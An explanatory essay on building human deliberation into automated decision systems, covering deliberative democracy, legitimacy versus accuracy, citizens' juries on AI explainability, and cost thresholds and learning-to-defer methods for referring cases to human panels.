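# Building human deliberation into automated decision systems

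## What does it mean to build deliberation into an automated decision rule?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, decisions about people. Governments and companies use these systems to assess benefit claims, screen job applicants, advise judges on bail and remove posts from social media. Each system has a decision rule, the procedure that turns the facts of a case into an outcome. Programmers may write the rule by hand ("refuse the refund after 30 days"), or a machine-learning system may derive it from past cases. Building deliberation into the rule means that, before the outcome is fixed, people settle some of what the rule decides by exchanging reasons with a willingness to change their minds.

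Imagine a social media platform that has to settle 10,000 disputed cases a day. In each case one user has reported a post as harassment and the author denies it. The platform can leave the post up, attach a warning label or take it down. A classifier, a program that has learned from earlier cases, gives every post a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the harassment policy, and a fully automatic rule turns that score straight into an outcome. Adding people changes the rule to "decide automatically unless the referral rule sends the case to people". If x stands for the facts of a case:

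decision(x) = people(x) if refer(x) = yes; otherwise auto(x)

Suppose the referral rule picks out posts with scores close to the borderline, and 2 per cent of posts fall there. People then decide 200 cases a day and the software decides 9,800. (Training software to choose those cases well is a research problem of its own, which computer scientists call learning to defer.)

Deliberation fits most obviously in people(x), but it can also shape the other two terms. The automatic part reflects a view of what harassment is, and the referral rule reflects a view of which posts people should review. A group could debate both beforehand. But the formula doesn't require the people to talk to one another. The platform could give its 200 posts to contractors who work alone, or to a crowd that votes by clicking, and this would involve humans without any deliberation.

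### Deliberation and aggregation

Deliberative democracy is the view that collective decisions get their legitimacy from reasons exchanged among the people they affect, not from counting votes alone. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave the idea its best-known test, the discourse principle. Habermas (1998) states that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it "as participants in a practical discourse". He thought Immanuel Kant wrongly assumed that each person could run such a test alone, by imagining everyone else's situation. Habermas argued that this fails once people's lives and interests differ widely. A policy team uses roughly the method he rejected when it drafts a harassment rule by imagining how various users would react to it.

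Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) is an influential early statement of the view. In the passage that Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*, the members of a democratic association justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens", and they regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that they provide a framework for doing so.

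Unlike deliberation, aggregation combines separate votes, ratings or preferences into one result without anyone having to give a reason. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) describes an aggregation rule as a function that takes individual votes and returns a collective decision. He defines deliberation as a communication procedure, usually before a decision, that aims at discussion that is substantive (about the options and the reasons for them), balanced and civil. The two can be combined, and mostly they have to be, because discussion seldom ends in unanimity, which makes "first talk, then vote" the realistic model.

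It is fair to ask why anyone should bother with the talking if a vote comes anyway. One answer comes from a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Suppose that reviewers of a post split into three equal camps:

- The first camp prefers removal to a label, and a label to leaving the post alone.
- The second prefers a label to leaving it alone, and leaving it alone to removal.
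- The third prefers leaving it alone to removal, and removal to a label, perhaps because its members think a label insinuates what the platform will not say openly.

Suppose two thirds of a platform's reviewers prefer removing a post to labeling it, two thirds prefer labeling it to leaving it alone, and two thirds prefer leaving it alone to removing it. Every option loses to another, so the platform has no consistent majority preference to follow. Discussion then persuades everyone to see the options as steps on a single scale of severity, and the reviewers who most want to leave the post alone move removal to the bottom of their ranking. Nobody's first choice has changed, but labeling now beats both other options by two to one.

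List calls it a meta-consensus when people still disagree about the answer but agree on what the disagreement is about. Dryzek and List (2003) argued in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* that deliberation can create the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results, and concluded that democracy "must have a deliberative aspect".

There is some evidence for this effect. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing papers and a weekend of group discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. List reports a study of nine such polls on thirteen issues, in which preferences tended to lie closer to a single shared scale afterwards. The shift was larger on issues such as energy supply, where few people arrive with fixed opinions, than on the future of the Australian monarchy. This is only partly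 encouraging for a platform, because its hardest cases are presumably more like the monarchy than energy supply. Cycles like the one above also seem to be rare in practice, so the paradox can be only part of the argument for deliberation. Groups of like-minded people also sometimes become more extreme after a discussion, so a designer has good reason to care about who takes part.

A mini-public is one way of controlling that. Organisers choose a small group by lot so that it resembles a wider population, and the group hears evidence, deliberates and reports. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are the familiar forms. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that also requires the discussion to be consequential, so a panel whose report is ignored would not qualify.

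Resemblance is not entirely neutral, because somebody has to decide which characteristics the group must mirror. Ohren and colleagues recount how a selection algorithm for the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate, excluded people from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness, although these states are among the places most threatened by climate change. The imaginary platform would face a similar problem, because a group that mirrored its users might leave out the people those users write about.

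### Legitimacy and accuracy

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that even if the platform's classifier improved until it agreed with careful human reviewers 99 times in 100, the company would still not have shown that it has any right to decide. The paper borrows the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they exercise it, and to what end. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency all concern how power is exercised. Someone with an excellent investment record might manage a spendthrift friend's money far better than the friend does, but that gives them no right to take over the friend's bank account. Normative legitimacy concerns whether a decision-maker has the right to decide, judged by a standard such as democratic authorisation.

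Perceived legitimacy is a fact about people's attitudes. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the acceptance of authority by those subject to it. Researchers can measure this acceptance with surveys or observe it in behaviour. It matters in practice because people who accept an institution's authority are more willing to go along with decisions they dislike. The concept derives from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined legitimacy without normative criteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010).

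People can approve of an institution that doesn't deserve their approval. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Enron and Volkswagen, which the public considered upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. They expect automated systems to be especially prone to this, because people stop questioning what they use every day and because software seems objective. If users say in a survey that they approve of the platform's process, that is therefore weak evidence that the process deserves approval, though public disapproval can still force a company to change.

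Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can confer the right to make high-stakes decisions, since people often do not know that a system is judging them, or have no alternative. Reasons that no reasonable person could reject cannot settle a question as specific as what error rate is acceptable. They put more hope in democratic authorisation, which they understand as equal influence over the decision.

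A plain vote can give everyone equal influence, so a standard of equal influence does not by itself require deliberation. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Lafont uses a different standard, in which people are entitled to an equal opportunity to take part in the discussion, while better reasons ought to have more influence on the result. She also warns that deliberation need not be democratic. If its only purpose were to produce correct answers, an elite of experts might supply them more reliably than the public. An appeals board of eminent lawyers may deliberate very well but would still need some other justification for deciding on behalf of the platform's users.

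Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the correct answer, is sometimes simpler than legitimacy. When the dispute is over whether a parcel arrived, there is a correct answer. Even then, an accuracy figure can hide a choice about who bears the errors. Two versions of the platform's rule could each be right in 95 per cent of cases and so wrong in 500 a day. One removes 400 innocent posts and leaves up 100 abusive ones, while the other removes 100 innocent posts and leaves up 400 abusive ones. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point about software that predicts reoffending. Someone has to decide how to trade needless detentions against releases that end in another crime, and reasonable people will decide differently.

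The difficulty is greater when people disagree about what harassment is, because there is then no agreed set of correct answers to test the software against. Researchers can still measure how often its outcomes match a stated reference, such as the judgement of trained experts, but a score of 90 per cent does not show whether the experts' values are the right ones to follow.

### From one human in the loop to several publics

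The engineers who first put people into automatic systems were not thinking about disagreements of this kind. The term "human in the loop" comes from supervisory control, the study of operators who oversee machinery. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) identifies two functions of such an operator: catching mistakes, such as an applicant's wrong age in a credit-scoring system, and being accountable when things go badly. Both functions assume that everyone concerned wants the same thing, as passengers and pilot all want the plane to land safely. An employee of the platform can notice that the classifier has labeled a quoted threat as a real one, but when users disagree over whether swearing at a politician is harassment, the employee can only impose a personal view.

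For systems with wide social effects, Rahwan proposed the formula "SITL = HITL + Social Contract". Society in the loop is a human in the loop plus an agreement among the people the system affects. Society has to decide which values the system should trade against each other, such as privacy and security, and who should bear the burdens. If a change to driverless cars makes passengers safer at some risk to pedestrians, society should decide whether to accept it, not the programmer or one supervisor. Rahwan also noted that this loop is slow and resembles public feedback on legislation more than a check on individual decisions. On the platform, it would therefore mostly change the automatic part of the rule.

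The essay says less about how society would come to agree. Most of the tools Rahwan lists aggregate individual views: online surveys (his own, on dilemmas for driverless cars, had collected over 30 million decisions), automated analysis of sentiment on social media, and algorithms that combine preferences. He also mentions a proposal to compute what rational people would accept if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian, but nobody holds that negotiation. Rahwan takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's complaint that public opinion does not reason or bargain, and replies that experts alone cannot dictate a society's values. That seems right, but the complaint applies most strongly to opinions that people have never had to defend to one another, which are the kind that surveys collect.

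In *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) propose discussion in place of surveys. They object to treating human values as a sum of individual answers to dilemmas, and they write of "publics" in the plural because the groups a system affects have competing interests and unequal power. In their view, strangers become a public only when an issue brings them together, so somebody has to make the issue visible and provide a place to argue about it.

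Shen and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and the dispute over which measure of fairness it should satisfy. A poll would identify the most popular measure. Shen and colleagues would first show participants where their priorities conflict. Officials may care most about overall accuracy, while defendants may care most about the false positive rate, the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the software flags as likely to. Each side would then have to explain its view to the other, and participants might write a policy proposal together instead of voting. Shen and colleagues do not always expect consensus. Their position paper sets out a research agenda but does not test the approach, and it leaves open what a system's operator should do if the groups still disagree after deliberating. Ohren and colleagues have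 since proposed a "democracy-in-the-loop", in which mini-publics have continuing control.

### Where deliberation can enter

On the platform, people could deliberate at any of three points:

- **Before the system runs.** A mini-public argues over what counts as harassment, and engineers write or train its answer into the rule. This prior deliberation affects all 10,000 daily cases, although its members may never see one of them.
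- **While a case is being decided.** The referral rule sends the post to a panel, and the outcome waits for the panel's decision.
- **On appeal.** The software has already decided, the losing party objects, and a panel can reverse the outcome. The cases that reach people are then the ones somebody cared enough to contest, which need not be the ones the software got wrong.

These arrangements give people different kinds of control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes constitutive human involvement, which it compares to a gate, from corrective involvement, which it compares to a switch. Involvement is constitutive when the process cannot produce an outcome without it, and corrective when the process reaches an outcome by default and a person can step in to prevent or change it. For example, a button for approving the removal of posts and a button for vetoing it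 may look much alike on a reviewer's screen, but when the reviewer is away, the approval system stops removing posts while the veto system continues.

A panel that decides referred posts is a gate if one considers only those posts. Baum and Laux stress that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Across all the platform's posts, the panel fits neither definition, because 200 outcomes require it and the other 9,800 do not. A small design change can also turn the panel into a switch. This happens if the software's provisional outcome takes effect whenever the panel has not answered within 48 hours, and in a busy week the software may then decide most of the referred cases. A gate also does not guarantee deliberation, because reviewers can approve every outcome after a glance without exchanging reasons.

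Appeals are corrective, since the software's outcome stands unless somebody challenges it. A panel can prevent a wrongful removal only if the post stays up until the panel rules. If it rules a week after the removal, it can only restore the post, which may no longer be relevant by then.

Prior deliberation comes closest to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, in which people set limits on a system's decisions in advance and do not watch it make them. Baum and Laux require that people be able to inspect how the system behaves in operation and revise the limits accordingly. A platform would plausibly meet that condition if it reconvened its mini-public every year to review a sample of that year's decisions. If it convened the group once and then fixed the answer for the life of the system, Baum and Laux would class the result as ordinary design.

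## Which automated decisions call for deliberation?

Many automated decisions about people depend on facts. If a benefits office and a claimant disagree about how much rent the claimant pays, somebody can check the lease, and a citizens' jury would have nothing to discuss. Other disputes are about preferences, as when two friends want different holidays and need to compromise. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes both from moral disagreement, in which people dispute what is right or valuable. It is much less clear what people need to resolve moral disagreements, such as whether younger patients should get donated kidneys first.

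The case for deliberation rests mainly on moral disagreements, because software can settle them without anyone noticing that there was a choice to make.

### Value choices inside the rule

In July 2021 Manny Marotta, who ran an Instagram account reporting the news from a century earlier, posted that the Nazi party had elected Adolf Hitler as its leader. Instagram's software removed the post. Marotta appealed, but Instagram rejected the appeal, saying the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations".

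In *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), the legal scholars Elkin-Koren and Perel think that Hitler's name or photograph probably triggered the removal. They leave open whether the outcome was right. They object that filtering software applies a single trade-off between free speech and other values, fixed in advance, that people outside the company cannot see or dispute. If the post had gone to court, the parties would have argued about whether its educational value outweighed the risk that it would incite or mislead. Different courts might have reached different answers, and people who disliked the result could have pressed their representatives to change the law.

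This is a generous picture of the courts, since hardly anyone sues over a deleted post. Elkin-Koren and Perel accept that traditional legal procedures could not handle the volume of posts that platforms moderate. They propose instead to divide a moderation system's functions, as in the separation of powers, and to add algorithms that contest the filter's decisions as an opposing party would in a trial. Their argument therefore supports public debate about the limits of speech more strongly than a human panel for every disputed post.

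Public agencies make similar choices, and they can change them whenever they update a model. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that courts, Congress and the public can hold an agency to account only if they can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind its decisions. It also proposes a legal test for when updating a model amounts to amending the rule that the model applies. Suppose a welfare agency retrains its fraud detector, and the new version catches a few more frauds but also stops payments to twice as many honest claimants as before. The engineers may log this as routine maintenance, although the legislature would have debated the same change if a minister had proposed it in a bill. Under a test like Caputo's, the agency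 would have to follow a legal process for the change and could not treat it as purely technical.

### The case against

The best-known sceptic, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions. Sceptics and supporters of democratisation are closer than this title suggests. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) dismiss eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, but they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

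One of Himmelreich's objections is that a new forum for the software used by hospitals, police forces and welfare offices would be redundant, because legislatures and regulators already govern these bodies. *Power to the People?* (2022), which regards participation as an important tool when used carefully, similarly argues that exercises convened by private companies cannot replace democratic politics and that some norms are better left to law.

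The reply to the redundancy objection is that elected institutions have often not considered the matter. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, cite research finding that civil servants in Dutch municipalities introduced such systems on their own authority, without a policy choice by elected politicians. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) adds that, apart from the EU AI Act's bans on a few kinds of system, most existing initiatives do not address whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection. The objection seems right where a legislature has debated the trade-off, but it is much weaker where the legislature passed a general statute and a contractor later chose the threshold.

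Himmelreich also objects that taking part requires time, money and connections, which the people most harmed by an unjust system tend to have least of. Formal procedures can also be very slow. Caputo gives the example of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years and required officials to process 700,000 public comments. That was a consultation, not a deliberation among citizens, but it shows how large a process can become when every affected party has a right to be heard. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would help some people. They concede that payment would do little for claimants who are unable to work, and so perhaps unable to take part, and that an agency would have to learn about those people's needs in other ways.

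A third worry is that majorities may ignore the minority that a biased system harms. Lin argues in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024) that Himmelreich's argument here mainly concerns democracy as competitive elections or the fair counting of votes. Mini-publics do more than count votes, and Lin cites evidence that their moderators can reduce the influence of more powerful participants. But Lin also asks who will choose the questions and whether governments and companies will follow only the answers that suit them. Lin calls it "democracy washing" when the label "democratizing AI" shields a company's practices from scrutiny.

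The hardest objection to answer concerns accuracy. Someone who arrives at a hospital with a suspected stroke wants the correct diagnosis and is unlikely to care whether a representative group debated it. Wielinga and Buijsman cite the philosopher Sune Holm, who defends this outlook. He holds that accuracy and fairness can fully explain why some algorithmic decisions are legitimate, and that accuracy matters more. On this view, deliberation is worthwhile only if it improves the results.

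Wielinga and Buijsman reply that people have a claim to be heard and taken seriously by decision-makers, even when this improves nothing else. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others determine the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable influence in return. Software that decides who is interviewed for a job or investigated for fraud can put people in that position. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that a fair process will sometimes reduce accuracy, and say that fairness should sometimes take priority. They do not say how much accuracy it would be right to give up, though presumably none should be given up in the stroke patient's case.

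Much of this conflict disappears when deliberation about general rules is separated from deliberation about individual cases. Patients can help decide which errors a diagnostic system should avoid, and whether a hospital should use it, without anyone deliberating over each brain scan. The conflict remains for decisions such as parole, where the merits of the individual case are in dispute and the person concerned may want to respond.

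### Three responses to moral disagreement

To see what a designer could do about moral disagreement, Robinson imagines an all-purpose "AI Decider" and asks how it should decide when the people it affects hold conflicting moral views. She finds three kinds of answer in the literature.

A *moral solution* applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores what the people involved think. A designer who believes that a health service should maximise years of life would give kidneys to younger patients first. But people disagree about which theory to apply. More careful versions look for principles that everybody accepts, such as human rights, or that everybody would accept if they did not know their own position in society (the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance"). Robinson thinks that these principles are a useful start but rarely settle the question. The principles that people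 actually agree on don't go far, and people can dispute both what they would agree to behind the veil and why that should bind them now.

A *compromise solution* combines people's conflicting views into a result that is meant to be fair or acceptable to them. One of Robinson's examples is work on kidney exchanges by Freedman and colleagues, who asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority, combined the answers into numerical weights, and used the weights to adjust a matching algorithm. Compromise is the most popular approach among AI researchers, perhaps because many treat moral disagreement as a clash of preferences.

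An *epistemic solution* treats the disagreement as evidence about which moral view is true. The system gives each view a probability and, in the best-known version, chooses the option with the highest expected moral value:

expected value of an option = sum, over all the views, of (probability of the view × value of the option if that view is correct)

In Robinson's illustration, Emma believes that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred believes they have no such duty. Suppose a system assigns each view a probability of 0.5 and uses these invented scores: keeping the money scores −100 if the duty exists and 0 if it does not, while donating scores 0 if the duty exists and −10 if it does not. The expected value is −50 for keeping the money and −5 for donating. The system therefore recommends donating, even though it assigns both views the same probability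 and a vote between Emma and Fred would have been a tie.

The calculation is less neutral than it looks, because somebody has to decide how bad each mistake would be, and people disagree about that as well. If the designer had scored the failure to donate at −5 instead of −100, the system would have recommended the holiday.

Robinson classes deliberation as a type of compromise solution, and only as a first step. It may help people understand what divides them, but another method usually has to follow, as in the "first talk, then vote" model. Deliberation could plausibly serve the epistemic approach too. Robinson stresses that any method depends on the quality of its inputs, and contrasts healthcare preferences that a system infers from people's Amazon purchases with views that it elicits from moral philosophers. Opinions that people have had to defend to one another are presumably better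 evidence than their purchases, though they may still be flawed.

She recommends choosing the design with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake combined with how much would be lost by it. She does not claim that this standard favors any one of the three designs. Designers who use it must still make a contestable choice, because people may disagree about how to handle their disagreement, and the system has to start with some method. But the idea of moral risk does suggest that deliberation has most to offer on trade-offs where a mistake would do serious harm and which no elected body has considered.

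### Why one human reviewer is not enough

Lawmakers have mostly preferred the simpler safeguard of having an official check what the software recommends. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An organisation can get round such a restriction by having an employee click "approve" on every case. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely.

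Green's main finding is that people tend to oversee algorithms badly even when they have real authority to overrule them. Many studies have found automation bias, a tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise the case less. Training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations are a common remedy, but in some experiments they made people trust incorrect recommendations more. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

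One reason to expect this is that an agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

A weak check can also be worse than none, because it shifts the blame. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the mistake on "sloppy" investigation and said the technology had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the leaders who bought such a system and the companies that sold it were mainly responsible.

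The studies in Green's survey predate today's far more capable AI, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones. Adding AI helped when people were the better performers, but adding people hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human reviewers will become less useful for checking accuracy as the software improves.

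Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound safe by saying there is a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does. They think the phrase "human in the loop" is itself misleading. Remotely operated machinery has a loop, because sensors send information to an operator whose commands travel back to the machine, but a system that rejects a loan application has no such return path. They advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. One could reasonably ask the same about a citizens' panel.

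Neither paper tests groups that deliberate, so the evidence does not show that a panel would do better than a lone reviewer. A panel that sees the machine's score before deliberating might defer to it just as readily. A panel could easily adopt a promising precaution that Green mentions and have its members make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which takes place before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that any human checks it proposes work. It would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm. Green argues that if an agency would not trust an algorithm without a human reviewer, adding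 one should not reassure it. The proposal brings in public judgement when officials choose the trade-offs, though it does not require the public to deliberate.

### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, deliberated about whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and questioned expert witnesses. On the third and fourth days they discussed four scenarios in small groups, and after each discussion they voted anonymously for one of three systems. The table gives the combined votes of the 36 jurors.

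| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: as accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: more accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The most accurate system, which gave no explanations, won 86 per cent of the votes for stroke and 92 per cent for kidneys, but only 25 per cent for recruitment and 22 per cent for criminal justice. On kidneys, a group in Coventry reasoned that "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, the jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate for the software to find, and wanted rejected applicants to get useful feedback. In criminal justice, many distrusted the data and questioned whether software could handle such a complicated judgement,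 although some hoped it would remove the prejudices of individual officers.

The kidney votes show why it matters to ask people about the whole trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Thirteen jurors said it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, yet 33 of the 36 chose the system that gave none. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88 per cent of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

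The juries also bear on the dispute over Holm's view. After deliberating, most jurors were content for a machine to diagnose strokes without explaining its diagnoses. Deliberation about a rule can end in a decision to leave individual cases to the software, or in different answers for different fields. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that citizens may not want a universal right to an explanation. Their findings informed guidance on explaining AI decisions from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute.

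A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 36 people. If they had been a random sample voting independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for support for the most accurate system would run from about 71 to 94 per cent for stroke and from about 12 to 38 per cent for criminal justice. Still, the percentages are poor estimates of what the British public thinks. The organisers matched the jurors to census figures on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, but recruited 89 per cent of them through a job website, and the jurors discussed each scenario together before voting on it.

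The subject matter also may not have caused the gap. In the healthcare scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Hearing from a rejected job applicant or a former prisoner might have changed some votes, in either direction. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to present a clear choice, but real systems do not always force one, because a simple model that people can understand is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. The study had no comparison group that voted without deliberating, so it cannot show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

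The two juries had the same witnesses, evidence and facilitators, and voted similarly on three of the scenarios. On recruitment, however, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. An employer who consulted only one jury would have got a clear answer only from Coventry.

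## How does the system choose which cases to send to people?

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry chose systems for whole fields, such as stroke care or recruitment, but a system in operation has to sort individual cases. Its referral rule usually compares the expected loss from letting the software decide with the expected loss from asking people.

### When is a panel worth its cost?

Take a dispute with two possible outcomes, such as removing a post or leaving it up. The comparison needs four quantities:

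- p, the model's confidence, is the probability that its answer is correct.
- L is the loss that a wrong decision causes.
- e is the panel's error rate.
- c is the cost of putting one case before the panel.

If the software decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the panel decides, the expected loss is eL, and somebody also has to pay c. Referring the case is cheaper when

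(1 − p)L > eL + c

Dividing by L and rearranging gives a threshold for confidence:

refer if p < 1 − e − c/L

Suppose the panel errs in 5 per cent of cases and costs €20 a case. (These and the other euro figures below are invented for illustration.) If a wrong decision does €200 of harm, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the system refers cases in which its confidence is below 85 per cent. If a wrong decision does €2,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 0.94. At €20 of harm, the threshold is negative and the system never refers a case, because the panel costs as much as the mistake it might prevent. When there are only two options, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so the panel is worth its cost only if a wrong decision does more than about €44 of harm.

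As a result, a shop could wrongly refuse a million €20 refunds, costing its customers €20 million, even if no single case was worth referring to a person. If customers want a say on refunds, they will have to deliberate about the refund rule itself, not individual cases.

L also depends heavily on whose losses are counted. A platform that counts only its own losses from a wrongful removal might set L at €20, while an author who makes a living from the account might value the same mistake at €2,000.

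The formula also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right in 85 per cent of the cases where it reports 85 per cent confidence. This is often untrue. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that human raters had already labeled. When the model gave a comment a 97 per cent chance of being toxic, on average only 49 per cent of the raters had called it toxic. A statistical correction reduced the typical gap on ordinary traffic from 33 to 13 percentage points. An operator who applied the 0.85 threshold to the raw scores would refer far too few cases.

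So far the panel's only benefit is that it may make fewer mistakes. But if people have a claim to be heard, as Wielinga and Buijsman argue, deliberation is worth something even when it leaves the outcome unchanged. Writing v for the value of a decision having been deliberated, the threshold becomes

refer if p < 1 − e − (c − v)/L

| Loss from a wrong decision | Refer below, if v = 0 | Refer below, if v = €10 |
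|---|---|---|
| €20 | never | never |
| €200 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| €2,000 | 0.94 | 0.945 |

A value of €10 makes the most difference when the stakes are moderate, because the system already refers most doubtful cases when L is €2,000, and the panel is still too expensive when L is €20. If v reached €30 at L = €200, the system would refer every case in which the model was less than certain.

No experiment can reveal the correct v, because v expresses how much a community cares about arguing its disputes out. The operator pays for the panel, so it has a reason to set v low, and leaving v out of the formula is the same as setting it to zero. Panel members who are paid per case have a reason to set it high. A legislature, a regulator or a mini-public would be a better choice to set it. Any of them might find it easier to fix a number of cases, such as 200 a day, than to put a price on deliberation.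 That number still implies a price, because whoever sets it has decided that the 201st case is not worth €20.

### Learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow derived a threshold of this kind in work published in 1957 and 1970, for machines that read printed characters and could reject those they were likely to misread. Chow gave each rejection a fixed penalty, which corresponds to the first formula with e set to zero.

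A single error rate is a crude measure of people's accuracy because they make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others. Suppose a panel errs on 3 per cent of posts that depend on an in-joke its members understand, but on 20 per cent of long, tangled threads. The model is 85 per cent confident about one post of each kind, and a mistake costs €200. The expected cost of leaving either post to the software is €30. The panel's expected cost, including €20 for the review itself, is €26 for the in-joke and €60 for the thread, so only the in-joke should go to people. A rule that used the panel's average error rate of 11.5 per cent would put the cost at €43 for each post and refer neither.

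Learning to defer replaces the average with an estimate for each case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained the model and the referral rule together. Each training example contains the facts of a case, the correct answer and an expert's answer. Training penalizes the system for its own mistakes when it decides a case, and for the expert's mistakes, plus any fee, when it defers. The model can then be bad at cases that people handle well, and training can focus on the rest.

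The resulting rule is fitted to the people in the training data and may be wrong for those who replace them. Another approach keeps the model fixed and learns only when to defer to a person, which would suit a platform that buys its model from a supplier.

Training is difficult because a small change to a model usually leaves its number of mistakes the same, so an algorithm that improves the model in small steps gets no information about which changes help. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Much of the theory, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), concerns which surrogate losses lead to the right referrals when there are several experts.

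*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can make the classifier itself worse, even though it gives the system more people to choose from for each case. The system has to learn whom to trust as well as when to ask, and with several experts this leads to underfitting, where the model fails to learn patterns in the data. With one expert, underfitting occurs only under specific conditions. The paper's remedy uses the evidence in each case to pick out one expert who is confident and correct, which makes the problem resemble the one-expert version.

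The training data can also be very expensive. Standard methods need an answer from every expert on every example, so 10,000 examples and eight experts would require 80,000 judgements. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes asking only some of the experts about each example. The problem is worse for a deliberating panel. At €20 a case, 10,000 decisions from a single panel would cost €200,000.

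Reviewers also have limited time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the penalty for referring a case depends on how busy the experts are, and the system learns when to refer cases while it operates. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) uses a queue to keep each reviewer's long-run workload within a limit while the system learns which reviewers are good at which cases.

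This makes sense for efficiency, but it can treat like cases differently. If a backlog adds €10 to the cost of a referral, the threshold at L = €200 drops from 0.85 to 0.80. A post with a confidence of 0.82 would then go to the software instead of the panel, and the person who wrote it could reasonably object that the panel would have reviewed the same post on a quieter day.

Another difficulty is that the system gets human answers only for the cases it refers. If it is confidently wrong about some type of post, it never refers those posts, so it never gets the human answers that would show the error.

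None of this research requires the experts to talk to one another. A designer could treat a panel as one expert with its own error rate and cost, but this works only where there is a correct answer to compare with the panel's.

### Why confidence misses contested cases

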